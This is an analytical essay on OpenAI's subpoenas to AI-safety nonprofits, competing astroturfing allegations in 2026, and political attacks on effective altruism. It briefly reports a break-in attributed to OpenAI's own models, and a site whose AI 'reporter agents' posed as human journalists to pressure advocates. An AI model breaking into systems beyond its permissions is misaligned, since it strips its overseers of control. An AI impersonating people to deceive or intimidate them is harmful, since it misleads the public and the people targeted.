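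In its subpoena to Johnston, OpenAI demanded the identities of all of The Midas Project's funders and every document the group had about OpenAI's governance, but didn't mention SB 53. It reportedly asked Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology about two other California bills, SB 1047 and AB 501. Musk had publicly supported SB 1047, which gives OpenAI a slightly better excuse for asking about that bill than for asking about SB 53.

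### OpenAI's reasons

Kwon argued that Musk was trying to damage OpenAI for his own financial benefit, and that Encode had been among the first outside groups to file in his support. He thought it strange for a safety organisation to side with Musk, and said Encode had not fully disclosed its funding, which "raises legitimate questions about what is going on". OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a commercial interest in harming the company.

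He called the subpoena "a routine step in litigation" and said it accused Encode of nothing and carried no penalty. He said that if Encode had no relevant documents, it could say so. He also said that OpenAI's outside law firm had used its usual vendor to deliver the papers, that deputies often do this work part-time, and that someone had called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time.

In a second post about the other recipients, Kwon said that several organisations, "some of them suddenly newly formed like the Midas Project", had campaigned in support of Musk's opposition to the restructuring, so OpenAI wanted to know who funded them and whether they were coordinating. On the demand for "all" documents on SB 53, he said lawyers normally start with broad wording and then negotiate what the recipient will produce.

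Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, told reporters that the critics "duck, dodge, bob, and weave on who is really funding them", according to The Decoder. She wanted to know whether their backers held direct stakes worth billions of dollars in OpenAI's competitors.

The public has an interest in knowing who pays for legal attacks. Peter Thiel, a billionaire with a grudge against the media company Gawker, secretly financed the lawsuit by the wrestler Hulk Hogan that bankrupted it in 2016. If Musk had secretly paid nonprofits to file briefs and run petitions against OpenAI, judges and attorneys general would have been right to want to know. His approach to Zuckerberg also shows that he was looking for allies.

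O'Leary's question has a partial answer. Encode's declared supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the fund's main donor, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. But OpenAI didn't need a subpoena to learn this, and Tallinn's Anthropic shares have no obvious bearing on whether Musk harassed OpenAI.

Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, accepted that the company's counterclaims entitled it to relevant information about Musk if its requests were narrow and well founded, but he thought they were neither. He wrote that Encode's brief already included information about funding, and that nonprofits often file such briefs without being subpoenaed. Delaware's attorney general had also filed one in the case and, he implied, had not received a subpoena. Page isn't neutral, since he had worked with several of the recipients on a letter opposing the restructuring,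 but anyone can check the breadth of the demands in the text that Kwon published.

Kwon is right that lawyers often ask for more than they expect to get. Two companies with large legal departments can easily negotiate over such a request, but Encode had three full-time employees and would have needed a lawyer even to start negotiating.

### Denials, costs and dissent

Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode, had nothing to do with SB 53, and had never spoken to the organisation. Johnston said he would have answered a question about Musk's money with "man I wish". The Midas Project had brought in less than $75,000 the previous year, he said, so Musk would have had to be "very thrifty about it". He denied that the group had formed suddenly in response to the lawsuit. He told Kwon that it was 19 months old and had said that Musk ran his AI company, xAI, so badly that OpenAI looked saintly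 by comparison (Landymore, in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*).

Judith Bell, chief impact officer of the San Francisco Foundation, said that its staff had met OpenAI representatives months before the subpoena arrived and explained that the foundation had no relationship with Musk, financial or otherwise. She called the subpoena "clearly a fishing expedition" to discover the foundation's strategy.

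James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that such requests would have a chilling effect, because the groups faced high legal fees whether they complied or fought. He said OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay those fees, and compared the subpoenas to Musk's lawsuits against nonprofits that had criticised X. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin estimated saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars.

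After receiving the subpoenas, Johnston tried to buy legal insurance for The Midas Project, but every insurer he approached turned him down, and at least one mentioned the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. He said that if someone wanted to restrict an organisation's speech, "making them uninsurable" would be one way to do it. This is his own account, and he hasn't named the insurers. Some of them may have learned of the dispute from press coverage that he had helped to create. Whether or not OpenAI wanted the refusals, an insurer can turn down a client simply because it expects large legal bills.

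Calvin and Johnston both kept speaking out and became much better known. It is harder to tell what happened to people who had talked to them in confidence. Johnston's group had helped to publish The OpenAI Files, a 50-page report that drew on private conversations with former employees, and the subpoena would have given OpenAI records of those conversations. A former employee who read about this might decide, without anyone knowing, not to speak to a watchdog.

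Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote on X that the affair "doesn't seem great", and that he might be risking his career by speaking up. He agreed that Musk was "certainly out to get us", but said OpenAI could fight him over matters that were already public, and should not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He recalled an earlier scandal over agreements that stopped departing employees from criticising the company. OpenAI had corrected that practice once it became public, but this time Kwon defended its actions.

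The journalist Timothy Lee wrote that in 20 years of covering similar cases he had never heard of a company behaving like this. He called the tactics "scorched-earth", which Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, thought was extremely exaggerated. Lee also suggested a less sinister explanation, that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. That would help explain why the demands were so wide, but it explains less well why Kwon defended them after seeing the reaction.

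### How the dispute ended

No court has publicly ruled on whether the subpoena to Encode was proper. Encode objected and refused to hand over its private communications, and Calvin said that OpenAI never replied to the objection. Kwon, however, said that the two sides' lawyers had civil exchanges, in which Calvin's lawyer said that some of the material didn't exist and refused to provide the rest. "Discovery is now closed, and that's that," Kwon wrote, meaning that the period for gathering evidence had ended.

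The closest thing to a ruling concerned OpenAI's wider search for evidence. A judge who had let the company investigate Musk's takeover plans reconsidered in August 2025, "having seen the scope of the discovery" it was attempting. Koenig (2025) reported on 29 August, in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*, that a magistrate judge had blocked further inquiries into the offer and any involvement by Meta and Zuckerberg until a later stage. The decision covered subjects OpenAI had raised with Encode, but it did not settle whether OpenAI could demand Encode's messages about SB 53. Calvin's remark that a judge had "chastised" the company is fair only if readers understand that the judge was not ruling on Encode's subpoena.

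OpenAI has not publicly shown that Musk paid any of the seven groups to oppose it. Its web page about the conflict, *The truth about Elon Musk and OpenAI*, accuses him of running a smear campaign and coordinating with Zuckerberg. The page doesn't mention any of the seven groups, although evidence that Musk was funding one of them would have considerably strengthened the accusation.

The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity was the most plausible suspect. It was too new to have filed tax documents showing its funding, and it had sponsored a bill that would have helped Musk by obstructing the restructuring. O'Leary noticed that some of its public positions resembled Musk's. After trying to subpoena the group, OpenAI complained to California's Fair Political Practices Commission, which enforces the state's lobbying rules (Newsmax, *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to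 Musk*, 2025). According to ChainCatcher, OpenAI alleged that the coalition might have invented its leaders' identities and failed to report lobbying expenses, and a spokesperson, Becky Warren, denied the allegations.

OpenAI suspected Musk of funding the coalition partly because its chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The Decoder reports that the homeowners were an elderly couple. OpenAI had good reason to ask who was funding the coalition, but an undisclosed donor could be almost anyone, and a company name containing "Tesla" is poor evidence that the donor was Musk.

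OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. In April 2026, a few weeks before Musk's case went to trial, Kwon asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior" (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026)). On 18 May a nine-person advisory jury found, after deliberating for two hours, that Musk had sued too late, and Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict. The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, as The Decoder (2026) noted from the verdict form. OpenAI's web page says the jury ruled against Musk after "carefully weighing all the evidence", which could lead readers to think the jury had rejected his accusations.

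The case continued after the verdict. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary, describes a second phase about competition, in which Musk and xAI accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of shutting out rivals. The judge appointed a mediator on 1 July. Musk had asked her for a separate final judgment on the first phase so that he could appeal at once, but by mid-August she had not granted it and he had not filed an appeal. On 10 August he and xAI formally denied OpenAI's counterclaims, which no court had yet decided. Those counterclaims had given OpenAI grounds for its subpoenas, so evidence of a link between Musk and one of the nonprofits could still appear.

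### Shared aims and coordination

Kwon inferred possible coordination partly from the fact that Encode and Musk both wanted to stop the restructuring. Coordination also requires them to agree on what each will do, and may involve one paying or directing the other. Their shared aim is weaker evidence of coordination if many groups like Encode would have opposed the restructuring without any help from Musk.

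Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI initially sees a 5% chance that Musk is secretly funding a given safety group, and that any group he funds will certainly oppose the restructuring. If only 10% of the groups he doesn't fund would oppose it, then learning that this group opposes it raises the chance to about 34%, which would justify some questions. If 90% of them would oppose it, the chance rises only to about 5.5%.

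The second assumption is much closer to the facts. OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the company and had a duty to humanity rather than to investors, so people worried about AI safety had an obvious reason to want it to keep that control. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI researcher, said in reply to Kwon that most people who work on AI safety were sceptical of the change. Former OpenAI employees and more than 50 Californian nonprofits and community groups also opposed it. Page added that Encode, The Midas Project, Ekō and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had all publicly criticised Musk.

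Some of the critics coordinated with one another. Encode worked on one open letter with The Midas Project and on another with Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The groups put their names on the letters, as most campaigns do. To show a secret arrangement with Musk, OpenAI would have needed other evidence, such as a payment, a message in which he asked for a brief, or a draft that his lawyers had edited.

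Private contact may not lead to joint action. Musk approached Zuckerberg about buying OpenAI, but neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed a letter of intent or made a bid, according to filings that Fortune (2026) describes. In Encode's case, OpenAI had not shown any contact at all.

The critics' claim that OpenAI meant to intimidate them is also an inference. All the recipients had challenged the restructuring, which is consistent with OpenAI punishing critics but also with it sincerely believing that Musk was recruiting them. The demand for everything about SB 53 is better evidence for the critics' claim, because OpenAI would not have needed it if it were looking only for links to Musk. But the demand doesn't show whether OpenAI's executives wanted to frighten Encode, wanted to learn its strategy, or approved a lawyer's draft without much thought.

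OpenAI could have investigated its suspicion with far less burden on the nonprofits. Musk was already a party to the case, so OpenAI's lawyers could have asked him for records of payments to the seven groups, and then asked the groups only about money or messages from him and his associates. This approach might have missed a donation made through an intermediary, but the lawyers could have followed up any sign of one with a subpoena narrower than those they sent.

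## Whether the public alarm or the backlash was staged

OpenAI had suspected Elon Musk of secretly organising a handful of nonprofits, but the accusations made in September 2026 were much broader. David Sacks and his supporters suggested that safety advocates had stage-managed a national alarm about AI. The Midas Project, one of the groups OpenAI had subpoenaed, published an article arguing that the AI industry was driving the backlash.

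### What counts as astroturfing

Both sides were in effect alleging astroturfing, a word that comes from a brand of artificial grass. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* defines it as hiding a message's sponsors so that it seems to come from ordinary citizens or grassroots groups. PauseAI campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI and was attacking the industry when it wrote this, but few people on either side would dispute the definition. It has three marks:

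1. Someone pays for the messages or directs them centrally.
2. The sponsor's role is concealed from the audience.
3. The messages seem to come from people acting on their own initiative.

A campaign needs all three to qualify. A television advertisement that names its sponsor has only the first. An anonymous blogger hides her name, but her writing doesn't qualify if nobody pays or directs her. Activists who know one another may agree to promote a friend's article on the morning it comes out. That takes some planning, and a stranger might mistake it for a spontaneous response, but each activist is giving her own opinion under her own name, and readers can look up where she works.

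Concealing payment for a political post isn't always illegal. Semafor's *California influencer disclosures offer a glimpse* describes how The Shade Room, a gossip account with 28 million Instagram followers, promoted Tom Steyer's campaign for governor of California in May 2026. Six days later it added a note that the campaign had paid it $25,000. California has strict rules on disclosing such payments, but federal campaigns can keep them secret because one agency polices hidden advertising, another polices political spending, and neither covers paid political posts.

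### Jacob Coxon's resignation

At 8:04 pm Eastern time on 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. According to Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, he wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology might kill everyone before the decade ends. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.

His account was less than a week old and had no followers, the Stanford Review reports, yet 27 members of Congress reposted the thread. It got more than 123 million views within a day. The pollster David Shor found that AI had gained as much importance for voters in one week as in the previous year. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Shor said AI still ranked only 22nd out of 39 issues.

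Sacks argued on *All-In* that the announcement had been planned. *Follow the Power*, an article by the commentator Alexander Muse in the newsletter amuse on X, gives the fullest version of Sacks's case. The Wall Street Journal published its exclusive on Coxon at 7:46 pm, 18 minutes before the thread appeared. The first three people to share the thread with a comment, all within 15 minutes, were professional advocates: Nathan Calvin of Encode, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project. The fourteenth person to do so, after about 27 minutes, worked on AI safety at Coefficient Giving.

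Sacks went further and suggested that Coxon, who had spent at most a few months at Anthropic, might have joined the company already planning to leave. In 2022, Coxon had received a scholarship of roughly $20,000 from a programme of Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Coxon told the television presenter Bret Baier that he had not worked with anyone. Muse writes that Sacks meant to question Coxon on *All-In*, but that Coxon cancelled on the morning of the recording.

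The timing of the Journal's story shows that Coxon planned the announcement, since he had already given the paper an interview. People with news to break often give interviews in advance, and newspapers often agree to hold the story until a set time. The timing doesn't show that anyone else was involved.

The fast reposts are harder to explain. Anyone who had read the Journal's story could have looked for Coxon's account, so the three advocates had 33 minutes to find it rather than 15. But an account with no followers is easy to miss, and Coxon or a friend may well have told at least one of them to watch for it. If so, his statement that he worked with no one was wrong, at least about the publicity. Such coordination still wouldn't be astroturfing, because all three posted under their own names and were already known for campaigning on AI.

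Muse admits that no document shows Jaan Tallinn, whose fund supports Encode and the AI Futures Project, directing anyone's post. He also admits that the scholarship is consistent with either explanation. He lists a grant to the AI Policy Institute, but Wildeford works for the AI Policy Network, and Muse doesn't explain how the two are connected.

He says the question could be settled by the messages that put the Journal in touch with Coxon and by a calendar showing why three advocates were at their keyboards at 8:04. Those records would show who arranged the publicity, but they would prove that Coxon was a plant only if they also showed that someone paid him or told him when to resign and what to write.

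Obsolete dismisses the whole theory, arguing that if an astroturfing campaign could get 100 million views in a day, the AI industry would have a much better image. This is a good argument that the audience was real, but a weaker one about how the thread began, because a planted message can also find a real audience.

Some of what followed looks suspicious only without the background. Bernie Sanders cited Coxon the morning after the thread to support a bill that would ban superintelligence, but he and Representative Greg Casar had announced the bill five days before the resignation. Sacks himself said he didn't think Sanders had planned any of it. Mowshowitz reports that the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had already persuaded Casar, so his support didn't depend on Coxon.

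Coxon soon began campaigning openly, and his alliance with Sanders and Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, was public. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon would appear at an event with them a week after resigning.

### The Stanford Review's network

The Stanford Review goes further than Sacks and argues that effective altruists ran a premeditated campaign for a government-mandated slowdown, using the Hugging Face break-in, a letter from AI company employees and finally Coxon.

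The Review's evidence consists mostly of biographies and grants. Two nonprofits, Encode and Guidelight AI Standards, helped organise *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter of 28 July. One of Guidelight's two leaders, Page Hedley, has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015 and spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016. The other, Steven Adler, donated to Jobs and Democracy, the super PAC funded largely through Public First. For Encode, the Review relies on the group's declared funders.

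The Review then discusses METR and Redwood Research, which published their report on the break-in two weeks before Coxon resigned. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, started an effective altruism society in Exeter in 2015. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center under Paul Christiano. Christiano once shared a home with Dario Amodei and is married to Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the report. Redwood shares some donors with Encode, and the Review also mentions whom one of Redwood's founders used to date.

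A few of these links can be checked against other facts:

- **Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute.** The Review describes Tallinn as the institute's current leader. He co-founded it, but its president is Max Tegmark. This is a mistake about who runs the institute, and it doesn't affect the institute's funding of Encode.
- **Hedley and FTX.** The Review notes that Longview Philanthropy, where Hedley was a director from 2024 to 2025, had received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. FTX collapsed in November 2022, more than a year before Hedley's time there, so the gift says very little about him.
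- **Encode and the employees' letter.** The Review quotes the letter's own acknowledgement of "organizational support" from Encode and Guidelight. The organisers had disclosed the connection themselves.
- **The FRONTIER Act.** The Review includes Jay Obernolte's bill in its sequence of events and notes that Anthropic is his largest campaign contributor. But the bill began close to a ceiling on state AI laws, which is what much of the industry had been lobbying for.

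The forum accounts, marriages and former jobs show that these people know one another, and the grants show that they share funders. Neither is surprising in a small field with one dominant funder. Almost any series of events involving AI safety organisations would be connected to the same people, whether or not anyone had coordinated it.

Evidence of concealed direction might be a plan written before the break-in, a donor's message telling METR when to publish, or a grant that required Encode to find an employee willing to resign. The Review has no such evidence. Its theory also requires the campaigners to have taken advantage of an attack by OpenAI's own models. They could prepare for such an attack in general terms but could not schedule it, and it is normal in politics to respond quickly to an event that proves your point.

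The Review's conclusion is surprisingly tentative. It acknowledges that a slowdown might reduce existential risk, then raises the possibility that safety is a distraction from the network's "ultimate motives", which it doesn't identify.

### Organised persuasion on the safety side

Safety advocates do organise to influence the public. In April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer described a Bay Area gathering on how to spread the message that rogue AI could wipe out humanity. Jeffrey Ladish, who left his job as a security engineer at Anthropic in 2022, joined a panel on talking to ordinary people about catastrophe. People can train to explain a belief they sincerely hold, though critics may find such training calculated.

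A campaign in Tennessee comes closer to astroturfing. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* reports that groups based in Washington and San Francisco run Tennesseans for AI Safety. The organisation promotes a commissioned poll showing overwhelming support for an AI safety bill in the state legislature. Elsewhere, a mass texting campaign used similar polling to urge voters to pressure their representatives.

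This campaign is run centrally, and its name suggests that people in Tennessee started it. Whether it conceals anything depends on how clearly it tells Tennesseans who runs it. National campaigns give their state branches local names, and many members of those branches do live in the state. But a resident who receives a text from "Tennesseans" would reasonably want to know if it was sent from San Francisco.

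### Who drove the backlash

*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), published on 25 September, makes the most detailed case against the backlash. It looks at what happened on X after Coxon resigned. The article appeared in Model Republic, which belongs to Johnston's own group, The Midas Project, so he was investigating people who were attacking his allies.

He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts and identify dozens of accounts promoting the backlash. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, including that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", that AI safety belongs to the "woke left", that METR can't be trusted, and that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. All nine had been around for some time but became much more common after the resignation.

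Johnston concluded that an overlapping group of accounts had produced and amplified much of the criticism. He linked them to the White House, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the *All-In* podcast, and three political groups: Leading the Future, Alliance for the Future and Innovation Council Action. But he found that people with no known ties to the industry had also posted heavily, including Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger". A few critics were on the left and dismissed fears about AI as industry hype. He acknowledged that well-funded groups were also promoting the alarm and deserved scepticism.

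The study shows who was talking, but it can't show that anyone coordinated them. Criticism would be expected to rise suddenly after a thread with 173 million views, even if every critic had acted alone. Johnston himself suggests that the attacks on METR probably followed from Amodei's essay of 12 September, which had made outside evaluators a subject of debate. He also chose accounts because they were promoting the backlash, and didn't compare them with a similar set of accounts promoting the alarm. A search for posts praising Coxon would presumably have turned up Encode, the AI Futures Project and their allies.

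Johnston writes that the accusation of running a messaging campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". He is right, but the same standard of proof must then apply to both sides. If connections between accounts were enough to prove that the industry staged the backlash, the connections the Stanford Review reported would also prove that effective altruists staged the alarm.

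Similar wording would be better evidence of coordination than similar timing. In January 2026, *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026) pointed to suspicious similarities in posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers, including Laura Loomer and Brad Parscale, who all opposed the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. People who have never discussed an export bill are unlikely to use the same phrases about it in the same week. But influencers often copy one another, so proof of coordination would require an invoice or a set of instructions.

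### Innovation Council Action

Innovation Council Action is behind the $100 million operation that Sacks blessed in March 2026. Its founder, former White House deputy chief of staff Taylor Budowich, told Fox News that the group would support policymakers who stood with Trump and "hold accountable the ones who don't" (*New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push*).

Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found no record in June that the group had spent anything on federal elections or on advertising with Meta or Google. An associated political committee had shut down, and a YouTube video celebrating American AI had 15 views. A spokesperson said that earlier reports of the group's spending and structure remained accurate and that the defunct committee had never been part of the plan, and called the article a "lame story".

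The group, a 501(c)(4), has not named its donors. Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* found that the group had deleted web pages describing worries about AI safety, job losses and data centres' energy use as "hoaxes". Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax in September, but he has used that word about so many things that it would be rash to attribute the remark to the group's influence.

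In November a company filing in Utah showed a closer connection to Sacks. Hashim (2026) reported in *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm* that two of the group's three directors, Mark Woolway and Brian Murray, were the president and chief operating officer of Craft Ventures, Sacks's investment firm. The firm replied that it was "not a donor or involved in the group" and that employees could serve on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity. Innovation Council Action and the White House did not respond to Hashim.

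Some people who accuse Encode of belonging to a hidden network rely on shared donors and old friendships. Having two of Sacks's senior colleagues on a three-person board is a much closer tie than either of those, but it doesn't show that Sacks runs the group, just as Cotra's former job doesn't show that Coefficient wrote METR's report.

The group posts videos of Sacks and Nvidia's Jensen Huang under its own name, so its advocacy is open, though its funding is undisclosed. Hashim adds that The Midas Project has compiled evidence suggesting that a paid influencer campaign amplified some of the videos. The campaign would be astroturfing if the influencers hid the payments, but for now the allegation comes from one of the group's opponents.

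### Build American AI and its contractors

The best evidence of astroturfing concerns Build American AI, the nonprofit sister organisation of Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by AI investors and executives. Build American AI's director, Nathan Leamer, often attacks AI critics on X under his own name. Nonzero's *AI and the New McCarthyism* notes that his profile there calls him a "Suburban Dad" but does not mention his job. The omission is a little evasive, though his job is easy to look up.

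**Paid influencers.** In spring 2026 a marketing agency called SM4 offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video that presented China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans. It approached, among others, Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who specialises in influencers and politics, who described the campaign in WIRED in May. According to her account, quoted in Obsolete, an SM4 staff member told her that the client was Build American AI and that the goal was to shift public debate subtly.

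This is the strongest evidence on either side. It comes from a reporter who received the offer herself and from someone working on the campaign, and it establishes that the campaign paid influencers and was centrally directed. Whether a particular video deceived its viewers depends on whether the influencer disclosed the payment. A campaign that aims to shift opinion subtly would have little reason to label its videos prominently, but Lorenz's account of the offer can't show how each video appeared.

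OpenAI told WIRED that it had no corporate affiliation with Build American AI or Leading the Future and had not funded them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally supports Leading the Future. But in a June text to a Transformer reporter, Leamer referred to OpenAI as a funder, which the company again denied.

In February PauseAI received an email from Michael Chen, who said he was a journalist at The Wire by Acutus and wanted a comment on "escalating anti-AI radicalism". Calvin received a similar request for an article about an AI bill in Tennessee. Model Republic looked for Chen and found no sign that such a reporter existed.

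Landymore's *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists* sets out the rest of Model Republic's evidence. A detection tool classified 97% of the site's articles as wholly or partly AI-generated. Such tools make mistakes, but the site's public code also contained fields for an "AI interviewer" and a "reporter agent", and its review of a typical article took 44 seconds. One article attacked John Sherman, an AI safety advocate, over a remark about burning data centres. The site had contacted his consulting firm's clients to ask whether they would keep working with him.

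It is therefore fairly certain that the reporters were fake. The evidence of a link to Leading the Future was originally much weaker. Only four posts on X had linked to the site, and two came from Patrick Hynes, who runs a public relations firm. His firm works for Targeted Victory, whose chief executive co-founded Leading the Future. Landymore called this "not a smoking gun".

Leading the Future's reply strengthened the link. The group denied using the platform, saying "We were not aware of this platform until we saw the article", but added that an outside vendor appeared to have used it without the group's knowledge, and that it had ended the vendor's contract.

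The denial is plausible. PauseAI reports that more than a third of the site's articles read like paid advocacy, and that these articles also promoted drug companies, cryptocurrency, natural gas and Republican Senate candidates. That looks more like a service with many customers than a project of one super PAC. But hiring contractors lets a political group benefit from methods it would not approve in writing. PauseAI goes too far when it says the trail leads to OpenAI, since the documented link is to a vendor of a group that OpenAI's president helps to fund.

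Lorenz and Johnston later connected Build American AI to two X accounts that appeared to be on opposite sides. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who worry about AI, while "John Doomer" pretended to be one of them. "John Doomer" claimed that an AI apocalypse was less than a year away and boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to clog their cooling systems. Another post combined a picture of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911". Two weeks after that post, Sam Altman's home was attacked, and people associated with Leading the Future blamed the attack on this kind of language.

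If Build American AI was behind the "John Doomer" account, this is the most serious of the three cases, because the group would have been inventing the extremism that its allies condemned. The name and the lint sound like jokes, so someone might defend the account as parody, but a reader who saw only the rifle would have had no way to tell. The evidence of a connection is weaker than in the other two cases. Leading the Future acknowledged that a vendor had used the news site, and Lorenz had a direct offer from the influencer agency, but the evidence linking Build American AI to the account comes from an investigation that Johnston, an opponent of the group, helped conduct. Payment records or the account's login history could confirm the link.

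*Bleeding the Future*, QuitGPT's campaign against Leading the Future, calls the account a "false flag" intended to frame activists. It qualifies the claim with "allegedly" and adds no evidence of its own.

| Case | Payment or central direction | Concealment | False appearance of spontaneity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon's resignation | He planned the launch; nobody has shown payment or outside direction | Possibly a private tip-off to advocates | Slight, since the launch was better prepared than it looked |
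| Employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier* | Encode and Guidelight helped to organise it | No, the letter named them | No |
| Tennesseans for AI Safety | Yes, by groups in Washington and San Francisco | Depends on what it tells residents | Possibly, because of the local name |
| Posts against safety groups after 8 September | Some posters work for industry-backed groups; no common direction shown | Some of the groups don't name their donors | Not shown |
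| Posts against the AI OVERWATCH Act | Suspected from similar posts | Suspected | Suspected |
| Innovation Council Action | Yes for its own posts; alleged for influencers | Donors undisclosed | Alleged for influencers only |
| Build American AI's influencer offers | Yes | Likely, unless the videos disclosed payment | Likely, on the same condition |
| The Wire by Acutus | A Leading the Future vendor used it; the group denies knowing | Yes | Yes |
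| "John Doomer" | Alleged | Yes, if the attribution is right | Yes, if the attribution is right |

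## The attack on effective altruism as an ideology

The Stanford Review treated forum accounts and student societies as clues to a hidden plan. In September 2026 Trump's officials and allies used the same ties to argue instead that effective altruism is itself a bad creed, and that nobody should trust warnings about AI from people who hold it. Because this accusation concerns beliefs and loyalties, safety groups could not answer it by publishing every grant and proving that nobody had coordinated.

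### Two weeks in September

On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development, and chip stocks fell. Scribner reported that on 14 September Trump told Nvidia's Jensen Huang that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". According to *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (Futrelle, 2026), Trump also began posting about it that day. He compared the danger to other supposed hoaxes, including global warming, and alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China.

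By the next day, the Defense Department had publicly blamed effective altruism (EA). One of its official accounts on X posted a picture of Trump with the words "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, the philosopher Peter Singer dates the interview to 15 September and says he thinks it was the first public suggestion that EA lay behind Amodei's essay.

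The broader accusation was already circulating before a government department adopted it as a slogan in September. David Sacks had been attacking EA for several years, Pete Hegseth had joked about "defective altruism", and in May a Breitbart columnist, John Nolte, accused EA of a "sinister globalist goal" of controlling AI. On 17 September, *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described the administration as casting effective altruists as the enemy. Two days later Trump promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry and announced he would create an "AI Force".

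Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells software to the military, made a more philosophical attack in a post on X the same month. Yáñez-Richards, writing for the news agency EFE, reports that he compared the obsession with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism. Sankar argued that a new vanguard claims special knowledge of humanity's probable future, much as the communist vanguard claimed to know where history was bound to go, and that both used an elaborate theory to conclude that a few enlightened people must restrict everyone else for their own good.

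### The memo that Axios obtained

In the week of 21 September, a memo about effective altruism circulated inside the White House. Curi and Caputo, who obtained a copy, report in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (2026) that a Trump political adviser who doesn't work for the White House wrote it. Some later coverage, including AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), called it "a White House memo", which makes it sound official. Singer says the memo was labelled opposition research in its title, the political campaign term for files of damaging material about rivals.

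The memo portrays EA as a fringe, cult-like group that "built the AI-doom pipeline". It claims the movement puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families", hypothetical future people over the living, and possible machine minds over Americans. It also brings up abortion, veganism and something like civil rights for "digital minds".

It names Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the EA network, and under the heading "The Anthropic knot" it points out that Daniela's husband, Holden Karnofsky, once led a philanthropy that funded AI safety. But Curi and Caputo note that it doesn't directly tie Amodei to any of the views on abortion, animals or digital minds. It also mentions the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried without linking him to those views, leaving readers to make the connections themselves.

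EA is an easy target for this kind of politics. In a 2024 survey that Forlini cites, 70% of effective altruists leaned left, about two-thirds were men, three-quarters were white, and the average age was 32. Dislike of Amodei was also partly personal. A senior official told Axios that months earlier the White House had advised against a meeting with Trump because "Dario's a little too weird".

### From shrimp to AI risk

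The posts and the memo never set out a complete argument. To give anyone a reason to disregard warnings about AI, they need something like this:

1. Effective altruists hold values that most Americans would reject.
2. AI safety organisations are effective altruist organisations.
3. They think AI is dangerous because of those values.
4. The public can therefore dismiss what they say about the danger.

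### What effective altruists value and pay for

The memo's reference to shrimp has a basis in fact. Hindustan Times' *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, which reprints an editorial from The Economist, lists shrimp welfare among the movement's major concerns. It adds that some effective altruists think insects' lives are worth more in total than human lives, because there are so many insects. The memo presents such views as typical of the movement and as a choice against families. But donating to shrimp welfare doesn't mean abandoning one's children, any more than donating to an opera house does. Effective altruism does ask people to care impartially about suffering, though, and many Americans would say they owe more to their neighbours.

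"Foreigners over citizens" is a hostile but recognisable description of EA's original programme. Singer reports that donors have given more than $2.6 billion to charities recommended by GiveWell, which compares charities' results, and that GiveWell expects this to save over 340,000 lives. That comes to about $7,600 a life. In a second article, Singer puts the donations at $1.4 billion for the same number of lives, or about $4,100 each, so the exact cost per life is uncertain. These donors send their money abroad because it would be hard to save an American's life for either sum.

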